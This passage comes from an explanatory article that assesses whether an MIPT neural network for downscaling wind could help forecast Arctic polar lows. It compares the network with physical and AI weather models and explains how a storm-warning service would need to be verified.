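Suppose the global model does forecast a polar low for noon tomorrow, but places it 150 km too far east, which is 25 cells on the network's 6 km grid. The storm on the input map looks plausible, and nothing on the map indicates that its position is wrong. The network applies the same kernels across the whole map, so its correction largely follows the storm's position in the input, and the output is a sharp, detailed polar low that is still 150 km too far east.

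In the invented example below, platform A lies under the real storm and platform B lies 150 km to the east.

| Invented wind speeds, m/s | Platform A | Platform B | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real wind | 24 | 8 | |
| Coarse forecast, storm 150 km off | 8 | 15 | 12.3 |
| The same with the network's detail | 8 | 22 | 15.0 |
| Coarse forecast, storm in the right place | 15 | 8 | 6.4 |
| The same with the network's detail | 22 | 8 | 1.4 |

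The added detail removes most of the error when the storm's position is right, but makes the forecast worse when the position is wrong. In that case, platform A gets no warning with or without the detail, and the detail may lead the crew at platform B to stop work for a storm that never comes. The detailed map would still be useful to a forecaster who knew how uncertain the position was, since it correctly shows that a storm with winds above 20 m/s is likely somewhere in the area.

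Part of such an error may come from timing, with the forecast storm following the right path but arriving early or late. A storm moving at 15 m/s covers 150 km in less than three hours. A timing error of that size matters less to a port deciding whether to close for the day than to a ship choosing when to cross.

A more detailed physical model does not necessarily predict a storm's position more accurately. In *A well-observed polar low* (2020), Stoll, Valkonen and colleagues examined a storm of 3–4 March 2008 that researchers had measured with instruments dropped from aircraft on three flights. They compared AROME-Arctic, MET Norway's regional model, with ECMWF's global one. Both simulated the storm reasonably well, and AROME-Arctic was better at small-scale extremes. But its error in the storm's position grew faster, probably because the convection it simulated produced larger disturbances.

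The MIPT network would avoid that problem. It adds detail after the global model has finished and feeds nothing back, so the storm would stay roughly where the global model put it. But the fine detail also could not influence the storm's later development, whereas in a regional model a small area of strong convection can deepen a cyclone over the following hours.

This method should work better for the bora than for a polar low. If the global model misplaces a large cyclone by 150 km, the wind may still blow across Novaya Zemlya, and the network has learned where to place the jet from seven years of examples. But it could get the bora's start, end and strength wrong, because these depend on the forecast wind and temperature near the ridge.

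An ensemble of forecasts is the best way to deal with the uncertain positions of polar lows. If a global centre supplied 50 forecasts of 72 hours each, the network could refine all 3,600 hourly maps in about four minutes. If 10 of the 50 then showed winds above 20 m/s at platform A, the forecaster could make a first estimate of 20% for the risk there. The ability to refine a whole ensemble may be the best reason to use the network in forecasting, but forecasters could trust such estimates only after comparing them with many real storms.

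### Forecast maps differ from the training maps

The network learned to correct ERA5, and its corrections may not suit a forecast, which differs from ERA5 in several ways. One difference is that ECMWF's global forecasting model has a grid spacing of about 9 km, so it already represents some of the detail that ERA5 lacks. Suppose ERA5 typically shows 12 m/s in a bora that reaches 19 m/s in WRF, and the network has learned to add 5 or 6 m/s. If the 9 km forecast already shows 16 m/s and the network adds the same amount, the result is 21 or 22 m/s, which is too strong. Averaging the forecast to 31 km first would reduce this double correction but not remove it, since the finer model also has higher mountains.

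Forecasts from global AI models can instead be too smooth. Nordhagen, Haugen and colleagues (2025) point out in *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched Grid* that many of these models, like the MIPT network, were trained to minimise squared error and so tend to blur whatever is hard to predict. A polar low may then appear in the forecast as a broad area of moderate wind. ERA5 would show the same storm more sharply, so the network might add too little wind to the blurred version, or none.

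Some AI weather models also do not produce all the data the network needs. GraphCast, a global model from Google DeepMind, does not forecast sea surface temperature, which is one of the network's seven inputs and its main indication of where the coast lies. A user could substitute the latest measured temperatures, since these change slowly. The time step is harder to work around. Many AI models produce a map only every six hours, and a storm moving at 15 m/s travels more than 300 km in that time. The MIPT network cannot fill in the hours between, so a small storm could cross a shipping lane without appearing there on any map.

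The obvious remedy is to retrain the network on old forecasts paired with WRF maps for the same hours. This is feasible, since Höhlein and colleagues trained their network on short forecasts. It works best for the first few hours, because longer forecasts often misplace small storms, and the retrained network would blur them even more.

Nordhagen and colleagues at MET Norway trained their AI weather model, Bris, in stages to handle the change from reanalysis to forecasting. They trained it first on 43 years of ERA5, then on six years of the maps from which ECMWF starts its real forecasts, and finally on about five years of similar maps from a Norwegian-led regional system. The second stage was meant to prepare the model for operational use.

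A short period of such retraining might leave the Arctic network with much of the correction it originally learned for ERA5. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three AI models on 178 tropical cyclones and found that the operational ones still produced storm intensities distributed much like ERA5's, even after further training on the starting maps of ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts.

### Physical models already forecast polar lows

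MET Norway has run AROME-Arctic since autumn 2015. The model produces forecasts four times a day on a 2.5 km grid, up to 66 hours ahead. Unlike the MIPT network, it starts from recent observations, including satellite measurements of wind over the sea. The satellite measurements are especially important because the region includes a large area of sea with few other measurements (MET Norway, *The AROME-Arctic weather model*). Grote, Støylen and Køltzow (2022) list services that depend on the model, including weather warnings, polar low forecasts and forecasts of ice building up on ships.

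Gunnar Noer, a meteorologist at MET Norway, told The Barents Observer in *A deadly polar low* that forecasters can now predict the vast majority of polar lows 12–24 hours ahead, and some even earlier with slightly more uncertainty. He attributed this mainly to better satellite coverage, but also to large improvements in the models. This is an experienced forecaster's summary rather than a measured hit rate, but it gives a rough idea of what a new system would have to beat.

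WRF could do the same job for the Kara Sea. The team's 6 km set-up is already fast enough for single storms. With boundary data from a forecast instead of past analyses, it would produce a detailed forecast without a neural network.

### Global AI models get the track right but the wind too weak

Global AI models use decades of past weather maps to learn how the weather changes from one time step to the next. They then forecast one step at a time, using each result as the next input, until they reach the target hour. In *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway*, Chen, Uebbing and colleagues tested two of these models, GraphCast and NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3, against ECMWF's high-resolution forecast at 12 stations from 2016 to 2022.

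| Forecasts 6–72 hours ahead | ECMWF | GraphCast | FourCastNet 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All winds, RMSE (m/s) | **2.89** | 2.94 | 2.96 |
| Winds of 10.8 m/s or more, RMSE (m/s) | 6.05 | 6.01 | **5.77** |
| Winds of 10.8 m/s or more, average error (m/s) | −5.50 | −5.43 | **−4.97** |

For ordinary winds the three were almost equal, and their errors grew slowly, from about 2.7–2.8 m/s at six hours to 3.1–3.2 m/s at 72 hours. All three predicted strong winds as far too weak. At three of the stations, when the measured wind rose by 10 m/s, the 24-hour forecasts rose by only 2.5–3.8 m/s. The forecasts had almost no skill for winds of force 10 or more on the Beaufort scale (about 25 m/s), which the worst polar lows and boras reach.

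Both AI models in the comparison started from ERA5, which would not have been available in time for a live forecast. ECMWF's forecast was also at a disadvantage, because the researchers used a version on a 0.25° grid instead of the original, finer one.

The pattern is similar in larger storms. In *Northern Hemisphere Midlatitude Cyclone Intensity Biases in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, Dacre, Charlton-Perez and colleagues (2026) followed more than 1,000 cyclones through the winter half-year of 2023–2024 in seven AI models. The models predicted the storms' paths about as accurately as ECMWF's physical model up to 10 days ahead, but their forecasts of storm intensity had a persistent error.

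A downscaling network could in principle supply the missing strength. *FuXi-TC* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for tropical cyclones. It takes the storm's path from FuXi, a global AI model, and uses a diffusion model to generate a more realistic intensity. *FuXi-TC* attributes the weak winds of AI models to the reanalysis data they were trained on. The MIPT network might correct some of this weakness, particularly near coasts, where a coarse grid makes similar errors in every storm. Chen and colleagues suggest either finer regional models or downscaling that includes local terrain, which the MIPT network leaves out.

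### A regional AI model that moves forward in time

Bris is the closest existing example of a fine-scale AI forecast for northern Europe. Its grid spacing is 2.5 km over the Nordic region and 31 km elsewhere, so it can follow a storm that forms far away without needing another model's data at the region's edges. It takes maps for the present and six hours earlier and calculates the weather six hours ahead, then uses that result to calculate the next six hours. Random numbers added inside the network make each run different, so repeated runs produce an ensemble of forecasts.

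Nordhagen and colleagues compared 30 such forecasts with MEPS, the regional physical ensemble that MET Norway runs with neighbouring countries' weather services. They scored both ensembles with the CRPS, at lead times up to 60 hours, against a year of measurements from 254 stations in Norway. Bris was 13% better for temperature and 10% better for air pressure, but only 0.8% better for wind. It was about equal or slightly worse at predicting whether the wind would exceed a given speed.

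A revised version of the paper includes Storm Dave, which hit southern Norway on 5 April 2026 with average winds of up to 37.9 m/s at a mountain station and 33.9 m/s on the coast. Forty-eight hours ahead, both Bris and MEPS gave a high probability of dangerous winds along the exposed coast, but low probabilities at some places where such winds occurred. Bris underestimated the peak, partly because the strongest winds fell between two of its six-hourly maps.

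The Bris forecasts also resembled one another too closely, so they understated the uncertainty. Nordhagen and colleagues attribute much of this to starting every forecast from the same map. They plan to vary the starting conditions and to retrain the model on 40 years of CARRA2, the new Arctic reanalysis, which could make the model more relevant to polar lows.

MET Norway has run Bris four times a day for internal use since October 2025. Ingstad, Haugen and colleagues describe a real-time set-up that produces 16 forecasts, with hourly values up to five days ahead, in a total of 20 minutes. They connected it to Yr, the institute's public forecast service, to evaluate what users would see, and continuously check it against MEPS. Bris is therefore much further developed than the MIPT network, although its fine grid does not extend to the Kara Sea.

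### Correcting WRF with observations

Krinitskiy's other project, which corrects WRF's errors, could be used directly in forecasting. Its network takes a series of WRF maps and returns a corrected series for the same hours, so the corrected forecast has the same lead time as the original. Golikov and colleagues trained several versions on data from January 2019 to August 2023, including readings from 46 weather stations.

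The researchers' slides show that a network can bring wind maps closer to a gridded data set while making them less accurate at weather stations. When they trained the network only on ERA5, the mean squared error of the corrected maps against ERA5 fell by 63–67%. At the stations, the temperature error fell by 8–12%, but the wind error rose by 3–5%. After they added station data to the training, WRF's corrected winds were more accurate at the stations than ERA5's, though the researchers noted that measurements from single points need careful handling.

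*Bias correction for numerical weather prediction with artificial neural networks* (Golikov, Krinitskiy and colleagues, 2025) added a term to the loss that penalises changes in WRF's small-scale detail. Without this term, a network could reduce its error by smoothing WRF's output until it resembled ERA5. The paper reports a significant reduction in error for the Barents and Kara Seas, but gives no scores by lead time. The method doesn't save any computing, because WRF still has to produce the forecast.

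### Chione, a 72-hour ice and weather service

The Shirshov Institute has a separate forecasting project with Skoltech, a research university in Moscow. Skoltech presented the project, called Chione, on 27 November 2025 (Skoltech, 2025). Chione forecasts the concentration, thickness and drift of sea ice, as well as weather and sea conditions, up to 72 hours ahead. It is intended for shipping and oil companies, ports and emergency centres.

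Chione relies on physical models: NEMO and SI3 for the ocean and ice, WRF for the atmosphere and WAVEWATCH III for the waves. AI helps bring observations into the calculation and make it faster and more accurate. Sergey Gulev, who heads a laboratory at the Shirshov Institute, said it also greatly increases the detail of the simulated processes. About ten people at the presentation received test access. Skoltech published no accuracy figures.

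The MIPT network would fit well into Chione, which already produces a forecast, includes a wave model and involves some of the same researchers. Vladimir Vanovskiy, who presented Chione's forecasting method, also co-wrote the work on correcting WRF. With the network, Chione could run a larger ensemble on a coarser grid and add wind detail afterwards. However, Skoltech does not mention the network, and the AI that Gulev described may be something else.

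| System | Source of the fine detail | Lead time | Published evidence of wind or storm skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AROME-Arctic | physical model, 2.5 km | 66 hours | better than ECMWF at small-scale extremes in one polar low |
| GraphCast and FourCastNet 3 | none, about 0.25° | tested to 72 hours | close to ECMWF at 12 stations; strong winds about 5 m/s too weak |
| Bris | AI model, 2.5 km | tested to 60 hours | 0.8% better than MEPS for wind |
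| Corrected WRF | physical model with AI correction | that of the WRF forecast | wind better than ERA5 at stations if trained on them |
| Chione | physical models with AI | 72 hours | none |
| MIPT network with a global forecast | AI downscaling, 6 km | that of the global forecast | none; untested |

The scores come from different places and periods, so they do not rank the systems.

### What tested forecast skill looks like

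Google DeepMind's cyclone model is an example of how thoroughly a storm-forecasting model can be tested. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Nature* on 6 August, the model's three-day forecasts of tropical cyclones are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Three days ahead, its typical error was about 100 km in position and about 11 knots (5.7 m/s) in maximum wind. The researchers compared it with leading physical models on past storms, and the US National Hurricane Center then used it during the 2025 season.

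One of those storms was Hurricane Melissa. Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind научился предсказывать опасные ураганы на сутки раньше* ("Google DeepMind has learned to predict dangerous hurricanes a day earlier"), an article for the Russian site iXBT, that five days before landfall the model gave an 80% probability that Melissa would head for Jamaica and reach category 5, the highest on the hurricane scale. Melissa did both. A single success cannot show whether 80% was the right probability, so the average over many storms matters more. The hurricane centre still treats the model as one tool among several.

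The DeepMind model predicts cyclone intensity well without a fine grid. Its maps have a spacing of 28 km, close to ERA5's, and the researchers say they do not fully understand why it does so well. Part of the explanation may be that they trained it on expert records of nearly 5,000 historical cyclones as well as on weather maps, so it learned to predict a storm's maximum wind as a separate quantity. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* that other AI models still tend to underestimate the strength of these storms.

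Someone could try the same approach with polar lows, but the records are much sparser. Køltzow and colleagues started from a list of 341 storms over 22 years, and instruments measured the strongest winds in few of them. Forecasts would also need to be more accurate. With an error of 100 km, a coast is usually still within reach of a hurricane's outer winds, but the area of dangerous wind in a polar low may be only 50 by 100 km, so a forecast with the same error could miss it altogether.

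No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how well AI forecasts polar lows specifically. In the closest work, MET Norway (2025) tested a neural network for detecting polar lows in satellite radar images, to see whether it could tell them apart from similar weather and whether the images arrived early enough to help forecasters. Such a tool could confirm that a storm has formed, but not predict one.

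### What a storm-warning service would have to show

A useful test would score the forecasts separately at each lead time, for example 6, 12, 24 and 48 hours, and compare them with those from AROME-Arctic or WRF. An average over all lead times could hide the fact that a system works well for six hours and fails after that. Lead time should be counted from when the user receives the forecast, not from the time of the observations behind it.

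Overall accuracy would be almost meaningless, because polar lows are rare. Suppose a winter season of 180 days has 10 days with a polar low in the area. Someone who never issues a warning is right on 94% of days. Now suppose a service warns on 12 days, of which seven bring a storm and five do not, and it misses the other three storms. Its hit rate is 70%, and 42% of its warnings are false alarms. Chen and colleagues combine these counts in the equitable threat score, which subtracts the hits expected by luck:

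ETS = (H − H₀) / (H + M + F − H₀)

H₀ = (H + M) × (H + F) / N

H, M and F are the numbers of hits, misses and false alarms, and N is the number of days. Random warnings would get 0.67 hits here on average (10 × 12 / 180), so the service's ETS is 0.44. A perfect service would score 1, and random warnings would score about 0.

The service must also decide what counts as a hit. Hallerstig, Køltzow and Mayer (2024), in *Developing a methodology for user-oriented verification of polar low forecasts*, warn that even a small error in the position of dangerous winds can be fatal. They treat each area of harsh weather as an object and measure its size, shape and location. They also line up the forecast and the reference at the storm's centre and rotate both to the same wind direction, which separates errors in position from errors in the storm's structure. Applied to the MIPT network, this method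 would show whether the network produces a realistic storm even when the global forecast misplaces it. Hallerstig and colleagues tried the method on a storm from October 2019 and recommend simple counts of hits and misses to judge how many dangerous areas a forecast finds.

If the service gives probabilities, they have to be calibrated, which means that a storm should follow on about 20% of the occasions when it gives a 20% chance. The usual measure is the Brier score:

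BS = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the storm occurs and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gave the seasonal average of 5.6% every day would score 0.052 in the example above. A service has to score lower than that to be useful. The MIPT network would have to process an ensemble before anyone could calculate its score.

The last requirement is a live trial, in which the service stores every forecast before the outcome is known. Tests on past storms leave out late data, failed computers and changes to the global model. They also make it easier to choose favourable cases. If the network forecast seven out of 10 storms in one winter, its true hit rate could lie between about 35% and 93%, so the trial would need several seasons or a larger area.

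As of December 2026, the MIPT network had no known operational use. Neither Rezvov and colleagues nor TASS's June report names a weather service, shipping company or platform operator that uses it, or mentions a live trial, though a private trial is possible. The published tests contain no forecast that anyone could have issued as a warning.
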